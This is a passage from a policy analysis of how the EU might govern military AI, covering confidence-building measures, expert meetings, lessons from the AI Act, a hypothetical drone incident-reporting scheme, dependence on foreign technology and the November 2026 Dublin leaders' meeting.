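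In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers how each state behaves, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check that the other is complying.

### Why AI makes both types harder

Military AI is harder to inspect than tanks, because an army could replace a drone's software as soon as the inspectors leave. Romansky adds that rivals cannot easily judge what AI an army has, because private companies lead AI development and much of the technology is dual-use. Letting inspectors read the code would also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

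Even with access to the code, inspectors could not tell how a system will behave. Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, explain that developers of a neural network collect and balance data, then train, test and fine-tune the model. Nobody can explain exactly how the finished model stores what it has learned, and methods that make a model easier to explain also reduce its performance. Most models stop learning once they are in use, but some keep adapting to what they encounter. A government could describe its tests of such a system honestly and still be wrong about how it will behave a month later. Reinhold and colleagues see a case for banning this kind of learning in weapons that identify and attack targets without further human input.

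Unpredictable software also makes hotlines less useful, because the officer who answers needs to know what their own forces are doing. If software sends a drone across a border by mistake, the officer may not know why, and an honest "we are looking into it" can sound evasive. There may also be no time to call. Reinhold and colleagues cite the American research project Convergence, which aims to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

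Romansky nevertheless thinks that exchanging information can build trust without verification. This is plausible for some subjects. For example, a government could explain who may authorise an autonomous patrol, and its neighbours could compare the explanation with what they observe over several years. It is less plausible for a promise about software that nobody outside the army will see. Romansky also notes that several states want CBMs to accompany binding rules, not replace them. These states have reason to insist, because a government that opposes a treaty could keep offering exchanges of good practice instead.

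### What the expert meetings discussed

EU Cyber Direct's *Navigating the International and European Governance of Military AI* (2023) describes a private roundtable that Carnegie Europe, a think tank in Brussels, held with the UN research institute UNIDIR. In one session, participants discussed whether confidence-building measures (CBMs) for AI might begin with a single government, between governments, or between governments and industry. The speakers were an academic, a Dutch diplomat posted to NATO and the cyber coordinator of the European External Action Service (EEAS). In the other, officials from the EEAS and the European Defence Agency joined researchers to discuss how the EU should help build a European framework for civilian, dual-use and military AI. That question presupposed that the EU should have an active role.

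Ioana Pușcaș of UNIDIR moderated the session on confidence-building measures. In 2024 UNIDIR published her report on the subject, which Romansky cites on the difference between capability and behaviour. This is the clearest link between the roundtable and a later published argument, although Pușcaș could have written the report without the roundtable.

The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, which published Romansky's paper, has held the most meetings. Six research institutes run it, and it coordinates a network that the Council founded in 2010. EEAS officials gave the opening and closing remarks at its consultative meeting in June 2024, and the last session was on the military use of AI (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2024). The Council of the European Union's *List of working papers (WK) distributed to the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Subgroup* (2024)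 includes the programme of a seminar on AI and arms control planned for that October. National delegates received the programme four days after the draft of the UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI. The seminar was therefore timely, although the resolution's sponsors had already drafted their text.

A year later the consortium had turned to other subjects. On 16 September 2025 the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025) discussed missile defence, outer space, South Asia and Syria. Three days later, it devoted its session on new military technologies to quantum technology.

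The annual conferences produced more detailed public records. Brusasca (2024) reports in *The Thirteenth European Union Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Conference* that some speakers wanted to borrow risk-based models from civilian AI rules. Romansky's paper made the same case at length six months later. Other speakers doubted that traditional arms control could adapt to digital technologies that change so fast.

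At the next conference, the researcher Branka Marijan warned that AI can influence a military decision without making it, and that this influence is hard to regulate. *The Fourteenth European Union Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Conference* (Castelli, 2025) also reports that Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist, called for "shared risk awareness" as a basis for talks between rivals. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, recommended learning from the Cold War practice of announcing launches and exercises. Nicholas Marsh, a researcher on the arms trade, suggested that rules on AI in weapons could be part of a future peace agreement with Russia. None of these proposals, as reported, gave the EU a specific task.

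| Date | Organiser and meeting | Participants | Question about AI | Published conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2023 | Carnegie Europe and UNIDIR, roundtable | 29 scholars, experts and policymakers | How can CBMs emerge, and what should the EU do? | None in the organisers' summary |
| 24 January 2024 | Finnish Institute of International Affairs, seminar | Four speakers and an audience | How should the EU position itself? | Working paper the following month |
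| 10 and 13 June 2024 | Consortium, consultative meeting | Officials and researchers; four speakers on AI | How do armed forces use AI? | None in the agenda |
| 14 October 2024 | Consortium, seminar | Member states' delegates (invited) | What can arms control do about AI? | Background briefs, published in January 2025 |
| 12–13 November 2024 | Consortium, annual conference | Over 600, in person and online | Can arms control adapt to new technologies? | Speakers disagreed |
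| 10–11 November 2025 | Consortium, annual conference | 240 in person, from 55 countries | How does AI affect stability? | More work on reducing risks |

The meetings of 2026 covered broader subjects than the EU's role in military AI. UNIDIR's *Monitoring the frontiers of innovation* (2026) covers an event in Brussels on 23 March about how combinations of new technologies affect arms control. VCDNP's *UN Disarmament Fellows Visit to The Hague* (2026) describes an event on 16 June at which the consortium briefed diplomats from 23 countries on emerging technologies, export controls and space. According to the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Meeting of EU Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Directors* (2026), national officials were to meet in Kildare from 1 to 4 November to coordinate their positions on weapons. They probably discussed autonomous weapons, since the Geneva Review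 Conference began less than two weeks later.

Private meetings let officials admit doubts that they could not express in a negotiation, and the guest lists suggest which institutions take a subject seriously. But the meetings are poor evidence of what governments have agreed, because participants speak for themselves and outsiders cannot check what they said. It is better evidence when an idea later appears in an official text, although the idea may not have come from the workshops. In February 2025 the European Union told the OSCE that it supported exchanging best practices on military AI. The workshops may have encouraged this, but governments at the first REAIM summit had called for such exchanges two years earlier.

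The organisers' interests also matter. The EU helps fund the consortium and the research project behind the Finnish paper, so experts at such meetings are more likely to discuss how the EU should act than whether it should leave the subject to NATO or the UN, though this does not make their advice wrong.

### The Finnish survey and its options for the EU

The seminar announced in FIIA's *Governing Military AI in competitive times* (2024) drew on a survey by Erasmus University Rotterdam. Creutz and colleagues report that the researchers approached 2,996 people in late 2023 and received 479 replies (16%). Of the respondents, 73.2% agreed that the EU was willing to build a coalition for the global regulation of military AI, but only 50.8% thought it was able to, and 29% thought it was unable to.

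The experts gave less clear advice on how to proceed. About 67% wanted the EU to establish a new multilateral arrangement, and almost 60% wanted it to give priority to the CCW. Many must have supported both, since these were separate questions. Respondents split almost evenly, 41.8% to 40.3%, on whether the EU should stop judging partners by whether they are democracies. When asked which principles should guide the EU, they mentioned human control most often.

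The survey is a reasonable guide to what European specialists expected in 2023, but it cannot show what governments would accept. The researchers found people to survey mainly through European universities and institutes, and also approached speakers at the first REAIM summit and people who wrote about military AI on social media. They probably care more about regulation than the average defence official does, and those who cared most may have been the most likely to reply.

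From the results, Creutz and colleagues develop a strategy of using several kinds of cooperation at once:

- The EU could work with like-minded states through the G7 or the OECD, although neither dealt with military AI and both would have to widen their agendas.
- It could hold bilateral talks, above all with the United States and Japan.
- It could push for binding rules in the UN while also building on voluntary texts, such as the REAIM declarations or the American-led Political Declaration.
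- It could press China to accept a few narrow limits, such as keeping people in control of nuclear weapons.
- It could extend the AI Act's method of assessing risk to defence, so that American companies would have to follow it to sell in Europe.

The case for relying on the United States has weakened. Respondents named it more often than any other country as the EU's main partner on military AI, but it has since voted against UN resolutions on the subject. Creutz and colleagues had warned that a second Trump presidency could widen the differences between the EU and the United States. China accepted the narrow limit on nuclear weapons, but in an agreement with the United States that did not involve the EU. The proposal to extend the AI Act's method depends least on other governments, and Romansky develops a broader version of it.

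### Romansky's lessons from the AI Act

Romansky, an analyst at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, thinks talks on military AI have stalled because governments agree on principles but not on how to apply them. She sees the AI Act as an example of how to put principles into practice, and draws four lessons from it for global talks.

The first is to turn principles into practice. Romansky lists seven subjects on which the talks already overlap: international law, accountability, explainability, bias and harm, reliability, governability, and the exchange of practices. On accountability, for instance, the AI Act divides duties among the companies that develop, import, distribute and use a system. Negotiators could keep similar duties for military suppliers and concentrate on those of soldiers, such as what a commander must know about a system before using it. This is the most useful part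 of her argument, since many international texts list principles without assigning anyone a task. She is less convincing when she presents the Act as a guide to applying humanitarian law, because its only mention of international law in relation to military AI is to explain why it excludes military AI.

Romansky also wants negotiators to focus on risks by listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how serious each outcome is, and then deciding which uses to prohibit and which to allow under conditions. This would resemble the two-tier approach to autonomous weapons, but it could also cover other military AI. She believes states already largely agree on strict rules for nuclear command because a mistake there would be catastrophic, and suggests looking for similar cases. But governments disagree about whose risk counts. The AI Act deals with harm to people's health, safety and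 rights, whereas defence planners also consider the risk of losing a war. A drone swarm that Estonia considers protection could look like a threat to Russia.

Her third lesson is to involve many parties. The EU consulted a High-Level Expert Group on AI while preparing its AI rules, and a Global Tech Panel connected the civilian and security debates. Romansky finds the military equivalents weaker. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, whose work she coordinates, had 18 commissioners and about 40 experts but did not involve industry. A roundtable run by UNIDIR and Microsoft had 21 members from government, companies and universities. She wants both the commission and the roundtable to have more structure. She acknowledges that companies influence rules through a "back door", because their products can set standards before governments do. Giving companies more seats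 on a panel could increase that influence.

Finally, Romansky recommends an oversight body that could eventually arrange independent audits and develop methods for testing military AI. She accepts that it probably couldn't punish anyone, and that states are more likely to begin with a body that only gives expert advice, such as a scientific panel convened by UNIDIR. Such advice would help ministries that lack their own engineers, but it would do little to reassure a government that suspects a rival of lying.

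Romansky advises the EU to use its smaller members and make its policies more consistent. Small and middle powers can build coalitions that larger ones would find awkward, as Austria and others did for the mine ban. The Netherlands' work on REAIM and the first UN resolution supports her case, although the fall in endorsements at the 2026 summit suggests that such states are better at starting a process than at maintaining support for it. She also cites the Finnish survey as evidence that others widely accept the EU as a legitimate actor. This overstates the result, because respondents judged whether the EU was willing to lead, not whether it had a right to.

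She criticises EU policy as inconsistent because the European Commission keeps military AI out of its AI rules while paying for its development, and because the Parliament wants a ban while some governments see AI as essential to their defence. She argues that if the EU does not coordinate its policies, other states will take its proposals less seriously, and member states or even defence companies will have to manage the risks alone. The Commission's later strategy for promoting AI, which includes defence, has added to the inconsistency.

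### Whether a market law can guide rival armies

The comparison with the AI Act is weakest on incentives. A company follows the Act because it wants to sell in the EU and fears a fine. An army may gain more by keeping a rival uncertain, and no regulator can fine it for withholding information. Companies also give their records to an authority that must protect their trade secrets, whereas an army taking part in a confidence-building measure gives information to a state it may one day have to fight.

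Romansky argues that the negotiations on the AI Act were themselves a confidence-building measure (CBM), because governments, companies and experts spent years explaining their concerns to one another. The talks may well have built trust, but the governments involved did not expect to attack each other. EU rules also allowed a qualified majority in the Council to outvote the rest, and courts can settle disputes about what the Act means. Military rivals have no common legislature and, in most cases, no court that both would accept.

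She treats the European AI Board as the Act's oversight body, but the Board consists of member states' representatives and mainly advises and coordinates. National authorities and the Commission enforce the Act. States could copy the Board for military AI fairly easily, but the Board works only because those regulators have real powers.

The Act is more useful as a template for documents. Two armies could use the headings it sets for civilian providers' records, such as training data, accuracy and known limits, even if they disclosed much less under each. They would then at least be describing the same things, and omissions would be easy to see.

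The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea is a better model for incentives. Their ships had been following each other at close range and sometimes colliding. The two sides agreed on signals, banned mock attacks and met every year to review what had gone wrong. Neither could fine the other, but both wanted to keep a collision from starting a war. The agreement also dealt with visible conduct, so each navy could see whether the other complied. An agreement on how autonomous drones behave near a border could work in a similar way, without anyone inspecting the software. It would depend on reciprocity, which Creutz and colleagues consider the logical basis for governing military AI, since no great power is likely to limit itself alone.

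### An example: reporting AI incidents

EU members could first share reports of AI failures among themselves and later include other states. Romansky does not design such a system. To illustrate what one would involve, suppose an unarmed Finnish reconnaissance drone loses its satellite signal near the Russian border. Its navigation software mistakes one lake for another, and the drone flies five kilometres into Russia before its operator regains control.

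The operator's unit would save the flight data and tell the defence ministry at once. If Russia might mistake the flight for an attack, Finland itself would have to contact Moscow through whatever military or border channel was still open. The slower reports could go through the European Defence Agency.

| Recipient | When | What Finland reports | What it keeps secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Within minutes | The drone is unarmed and off course, and its last known position | The mission and the software |
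| Other EU defence ministries | Within ten days | The task, the conditions, the error, the operator's response and the product's name | The unit, the images and the source code |
| Close partners, such as Norway | After the repair | A summary of the failure and the solution | Details that would help someone jam or deceive the drone |
| Any state that reports in return | Once a year | The number of incidents of each type, and general rules for testing | Individual cases and test scores |

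The ten-day limit comes from the AI Act, which gives providers of high-risk civilian systems at most ten days to report a death. That is far too long in a border crisis but should be enough time for a first technical report.

Ministries could also share their testing methods, such as whether they test navigation software at night, in snow and under jamming. They should be more careful about sharing test results, because an enemy that learned the software often failed in snow could time an attack for winter.

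Sharing information about the fault within the EU would let any other member using the same product ground its drones immediately, until the supplier repaired the fault. But this would build expertise more than confidence. Only the message to Moscow and the yearly exchange with states outside the EU could reduce the danger of war.

The system is most likely to fail because of underreporting. An operator may fear for their career, a ministry may want to avoid embarrassment, and a supplier's contract may forbid disclosure. A single leak could also persuade governments to report only trivial cases. Civil aviation has reduced underreporting by protecting people who report honest mistakes, and defence ministries could do the same. Ministries may also struggle to decide what counts as an AI incident. If a drone drifted because of Russian jamming, one ministry might record a software failure and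 another an enemy attack, and the totals would be unreliable.

A rival could also use the system to deceive. If states routinely reported software faults, an aggressor would have a ready excuse for testing its neighbours' defences. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Belarus had warned Poland that drones were approaching and said that jamming had sent them off course. Poland's military chief called the warning helpful, but the Polish government concluded that Russia had sent the drones deliberately. The warning gave Poland's air defences more time but did not establish Russia's intent.

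Governments could limit this danger by treating a report as one piece of evidence and asking for flight data after repeated incidents. Russia would probably refuse to share such data while at war with Ukraine, so the EU would have to start without Russia. A trial among a few member states could still establish what counts as an AI incident and how much detail a ministry can safely share. Finland and Russia would need answers to the same questions before exchanging anything beyond an emergency call.

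## How far one region can govern a global technology

Even if all 27 EU governments agreed on strict rules for military AI, companies elsewhere would still develop most of the leading models, and armies elsewhere would decide how to use them. EU members are also rearming quickly, and some want to develop military AI with partners outside the EU.

### Dependence on foreign models and computing power

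Published data lag behind the technology, but they show Europe well behind the United States and China. Stanford University's AI Index credited American institutions with 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese ones with 15 and European ones with three. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving roughly 10% for all other countries, including EU members. The estimate is rough because Epoch had data on only 10–20% of that computing power.

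Military spending on AI is harder to compare because there is no common European total. The US Department of Defense requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, more than ten times what the European Defence Fund (EDF) awards each year for all projects. The real gap is smaller because national ministries pay for most European military technology.

In a note for the leaders' meeting in Dublin in November 2026, EU officials acknowledged that Europe depends on providers outside Europe for computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). They added that European investors had yet to match some of the large, risky investments that non-EU investors often make, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center of Sovereignty Push*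 (2026).

The armies with the most experience of using AI in combat are also outside the EU. Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* cites the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the American-Israeli strike that killed Iran's supreme leader in February 2026. The strike is weak evidence because Pearson mentions only precise intelligence and real-time location analysis, without saying what AI contributed.

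Dependence on foreign technology weakens the conditions Europe can set, because a buyer can only enforce what its supplier can deliver. Suppose a defence ministry orders planning software for a headquarters from a European firm, which builds it on an American model running on an American company's servers. The ministry wants an officer to approve every recommendation and the software to record each decision. The firm can do both because it writes that part of the program. The ministry also wants to know what data the model was trained on, and wants the model to behave in service as it did in tests. The firm needs the American developer's help with both, but the developer may regard the data as a trade secret and may update the model at any time. If the ministry insists on these conditions, it may have to accept a weaker model, so it will probably drop them.

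A foreign government can also interrupt the supply of technology. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images from the American company Maxar for several days during the war. Two months later the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Neither case involved an AI model, but American sanctions and export controls can apply to AI companies too. The US secretary of state told diplomats to play down the idea that Washington holds a "kill switch" over AI, according to Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI later this year*.

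The dependence is less serious for some military uses than for others. Software that recognises vehicles in drone footage can run on a small model that a European firm trains itself. Researchers at the Estonian institute ICDS (2026) see the greatest need for advanced models in coordinating operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. An army could run a model with published weights on its own servers, where no supplier could switch it off. However, Chinese companies developed many of the best of these models, and an army could not easily rule out hidden flaws. Europe also has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. Using that leverage against an ally would be risky.

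The EU is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. On 3 June 2026 the Commission published a "technological sovereignty" package with proposed laws on chips and on cloud and AI development. *EU Review* (2026), from the Irish think tank IIEA, describes the package's aims as relying less on American technology and avoiding conflict with the United States. Critics suggested the package might achieve neither. The Commission also plans seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres for developing models. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these have stalled because of a dispute between governments over the next EU budget. Even when finished, they will replace foreign data centres but still use foreign chips.

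### The Brussels effect and its limits for weapons

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide to keep selling in the EU. They may be able to follow looser rules elsewhere, but selling one product that meets the EU's rules everywhere can be cheaper than making separate versions. After the EU passed a law requiring a common charging port, Apple switched the iPhone to that port in all countries in 2023, more than a year before the deadline.

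Bradford lists five conditions for the effect, and weapons meet few of them.

| Condition | Phones | Armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | 450 million consumers | 27 separate defence ministries; the United States spends more than twice as much as all of them |
| A regulator with real powers | Authorities can fine companies and order recalls | The AI Act does not apply, and each ministry supervises its own purchases |
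| Rules stricter than elsewhere | Common charging port | No EU law on how armies must control weapons |
| Customers who cannot leave the market | Consumers live in the EU | Armies stay in the EU, but their governments can waive their own rules |
| One version is cheaper than several | Usually true of hardware | Manufacturers already adapt weapons for each customer |

The last condition is a problem for civilian AI too, because a company can easily switch off a software feature in one region. In 2024 Apple delayed several AI features in the EU, and Meta withheld a model that could interpret images. Both blamed EU rules. *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Csernatoni, 2024) argues that parts of the AI Act could considerably influence global markets, but that Europe could not set a comprehensive international standard alone. Most of the Act's high-risk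 duties will not apply until December 2027, so companies' behaviour so far provides little evidence for or against this view.

Governments that buy weapons specify what they want, so manufacturers have less reason to offer every buyer the same version. AI developers can also make separate military products. In 2025, Anthropic released models for American national security agencies, and these models refuse less often when handling classified material. European rules for Anthropic's civilian models would not automatically affect them.

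European ministries also have less bargaining power than the customers Bradford had in mind. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute calculated that the United States supplied 64% of the arms that European NATO members imported in 2020–24. European countries that fly the American F-35 fighter depend on the United States for software updates. They could ask for European limits on any AI in those updates, but if the United States refused, they would have no comparable aircraft to buy instead.

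The Brussels effect is more likely with general-purpose models. If a company sells the same model to banks in Frankfurt and to an army in Asia, the army also benefits from the testing and the protection against theft that the AI Act requires. The benefit is narrow because those duties do not cover how accurately the model identifies a military target.

Dual-use drones are less promising, because soldiers can remove a drone's safeguards after buying it. To protect themselves, soldiers on both sides in Ukraine have altered the software of Chinese civilian drones so that they no longer reveal the operator's position. Soldiers could remove a safety feature that EU law requires in farmers' drones just as quickly. Records of how a manufacturer trained and tested the software are more durable, since changing the drone does not erase them.

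Joint procurement would let ministries use their combined spending power instead of relying on consumers. Some evidence suggests that foreign governments value access to EU defence money. SAFE, the EU's loan scheme for buying weapons, generally requires at least 65% of a product's components by cost to come from the EU, Ukraine or a few associated countries. Canada agreed terms for joining in December 2025, a few days after talks with the United Kingdom collapsed over the price. These talks were about industry, not human control. But if the 19 governments that borrow through SAFE all required drones to record who approved each attack, manufacturers would have good reason to make that feature standard. The governments would first have to agree on the requirement, and a supplier could still disable the feature for other customers.

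### Rearmament and restraint

In June 2025 NATO's members committed to spending 5% of their national income on defence and related security by 2035, mainly because of Russia's war against Ukraine and American pressure. The war also gives armies a reason to want weapons with more autonomy, because drones hit their targets more often if they can finish an attack after jamming cuts their radio link.

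In a common drone design, the operator selects a vehicle on a screen and the software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres. The next step is to let the drone fly into a jammed area and look for a vehicle itself. This has an obvious military benefit, but no person checks the particular target before the attack. Governments can therefore move towards full autonomy through a series of reasonable improvements without ever deciding to do so.

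American companies have learned from the war in Ukraine by working alongside its army. Csernatoni calls the country a laboratory for military technology, where Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Clearview AI have supported the armed forces. European governments face pressure to catch up with both these companies and the United States. ICDS describes a US presidential memorandum calling for American forces to adopt the most advanced AI faster. Its researchers want European allies to speed up too, and think they can do so while keeping deployment safe and coherent. That would be harder for a ministry that must choose between more testing and earlier delivery.

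Critics can reasonably ask whether the EU can restrain a technology that it pays companies to develop. The Commission wants armed forces to adopt AI and also runs the ethics review of the projects it funds, so rejecting a project on ethical grounds would set back its own programme. No such rejection is known, and the newer programmes have weaker conditions, which supports the critics so far. A government in Africa or Latin America could fairly discount European speeches about human control if the EU is also paying for drone swarms.

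Other governments have separated the promotion of a technology from its regulation. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, partly because critics thought it was too lenient towards the industry. The EU could move the review of weapons projects to a body with no stake in the fund's success. Companies would complain about delay and governments would worry about secrecy, but both objections would be more serious if the new body also reviewed national projects.

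The best reply to the critics is that states that use a weapon have more influence over its norms than states that don't. A state that has no drones gives up nothing by opposing them. An army that uses them knows which limits work in practice, and when it accepts one, other armies can see that the limit is compatible with defending a country. States have accepted limits on weapons they owned or made before. The United States and Russia declared the world's largest stocks of chemical weapons and later declared them destroyed under the convention that bans them, although the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018 cast doubt on Russia's compliance. In 1995 Belgium, once a producer of anti-personnel mines, became the first country to ban them.

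States that use a weapon can use their influence to obtain permissive rules. In 2011 the United States backed a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. About 50 states, including Austria and Norway, opposed it because it would have legitimised weapons that a treaty had already banned. Users' influence is therefore evidence of restraint only if they give up something useful. The European Defence Fund's clause formally met that standard, but the weaker wording in the draft for the next budget probably would not. If that draft becomes law unchanged, the argument that the EU funds military AI to shape it will be much less convincing.

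### Agreements outside the EU

On 2 November 2026, Euronews reported that Germany and the United Kingdom planned to develop military AI together from 2027. Officials and companies from both countries were to meet in the spring to work out a plan, and the governments had not yet named any systems or budgets (*UK and Germany to jointly develop military AI in 2027*). The agreement is therefore a statement of intent, and its effects can only be estimated.

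Germany can move faster by working with the United Kingdom, because it needs the consent of one other government instead of 26. It can also gain a partner with large armed forces and a strong AI research sector. The United Kingdom is outside the EU, and its companies generally cannot receive European Defence Fund (EDF) grants, so an EU project would have been a poor way to involve them. Sharing software could also make it easier for the two armies to operate together within NATO.

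How much a joint defence project would weaken common rules depends on its terms. The European Defence Fund's condition on human control does not apply to projects paid for from national budgets. If Germany and the United Kingdom wrote a looser definition of control into a contract, companies would design their systems to meet it, and any country that joined later would have to accept those systems or pay for changes. Germany would then have a commercial reason to defend that definition in global talks. The two governments had already taken different positions in the Geneva talks.

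The agreement could also extend European rules. If Germany insisted that all joint systems meet the EDF's condition, British forces would use systems designed to an EU standard that the United Kingdom does not have to follow. Nothing published so far suggests that Germany has asked for this. The spring meeting would be the easiest time to raise it, because engineers would not yet have made the main design choices.

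Other coalitions have formed for different purposes. Since 2024 Latvia and the United Kingdom have led a group of countries that supplies drones to Ukraine. The group needs to deliver them quickly, so it is an unlikely place to negotiate limits on autonomy. In September 2026 the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, endorsed a joint declaration at the UN General Assembly calling for greater oversight of advanced AI models, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026). Ireland held the rotating presidency of the Council at the time and still found it useful to act with a coalition outside EU procedures.

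A coalition may also represent Europe in talks with Russia. At the Dublin meeting, European Council President António Costa announced a negotiating team for Ukraine made up of the EU institutions, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). EconoTimes notes that the European Council's account called this line-up a proposal. If a peace agreement included rules on drones or AI, as one researcher suggested at an EU conference in 2025, this group would be better placed to negotiate them than the EU's working parties. The group would include Britain, which is outside the EU, while 23 member states would have to rely on the EU institutions to represent them.

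Agreements outside the EU do not always weaken it. In 1985 five governments agreed at Schengen to remove controls at their shared borders, and the EU took over the resulting rules in 1999. A small group of governments could develop a good test for human control in the same way and offer it to the others. Schengen succeeded partly because its members wanted their neighbours to join and published the rules. Military projects involve more secrecy and often compete for customers, so their members have less reason to share.

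### What EU leaders discussed in Dublin

The leaders of the 27 member states met in Dublin on 13 November 2026 for their first strategic discussion devoted to AI. The meeting was informal, a format meant for open discussion (Irish presidency, *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*), and nothing the leaders said there changed EU law or the common position on autonomous weapons. A month earlier, the Irish government had launched a declaration on "trusted, safe and sovereign AI" at a separate AI conference in Dublin (Carolan, 2026, *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash*).

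Before the meeting, Costa had set three aims: making Europe more competitive in AI, giving it more control over the technology, and contributing to international cooperation on governance (quoted in The Brussels Times, *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week*, 2026). Much of the reported discussion was about money. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen estimated that Europe would need at least €500 billion in investment for its wider technological ambitions and expected about €30 billion for the seven gigafactories. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted European AI companies to find computing power, capital and customers within Europe.

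The leaders also discussed risks with two guests, Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The risks listed by EconoTimes were effects on fundamental rights, children, democracy, jobs, market concentration and cybersecurity, as well as AI's "wider safety and security implications". Costa stressed supervision and said afterwards, "Without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed." Two months earlier, von der Leyen had gone further by calling for limits on the pace of the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

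Neither Xinhua nor EconoTimes reported any discussion of autonomous weapons, although the Geneva conference on them opened the following Monday. The leaders may have raised the subject privately, or they may have considered it a matter for foreign ministers. Either way, they missed a chance to instruct their diplomats publicly when it might have mattered. They will return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium. AI's effects on society will also be a central theme of the EU's Social Summit that year.

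### The case for regional action and the case against

Supporters of regional action can argue that the EU can do some good without changing Russian or American behaviour. Its members spend hundreds of billions of euros a year on defence, and their own soldiers will use AI near civilians. A condition that keeps one badly tested targeting system from reaching those soldiers is worth having even if no other country copies it. If the EU waited for a global agreement, it would also have to accept whatever standards foreign suppliers choose while European armies are still deciding what to buy. Once those armies have trained their staff and connected their data to a system, replacing it will be expensive. The EU can act before then because it already has grants, loans and a law on general-purpose models.

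This argument is strongest for requirements that barely affect how well an army fights, such as records of training data, independent tests and logs of who approved an attack. It also depends on the EU enforcing its conditions.

Opponents can argue that European rules would mostly restrain governments that accept outside review of their weapons, which are among the least likely to misuse them, while Russia would keep any advantage that the EU gave up. This is a stronger objection than Europe's small share of the AI industry. Strict conditions could also make European firms slower or more expensive than their American competitors. Ministries under pressure would then buy more foreign systems, over whose design they have even less control. Pearson fears that, without limits on the leading powers, military AI governance "may reflect power politics more than shared principles".

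This objection is persuasive against a European ban on a capability that Russia keeps and uses, unless European armies have another way to defend themselves. It is much less persuasive against requirements for testing and record-keeping, which also help an army find faults before an enemy does. No one yet knows whether such requirements drive ministries to foreign suppliers, because the EU has not imposed them on a major weapons purchase.
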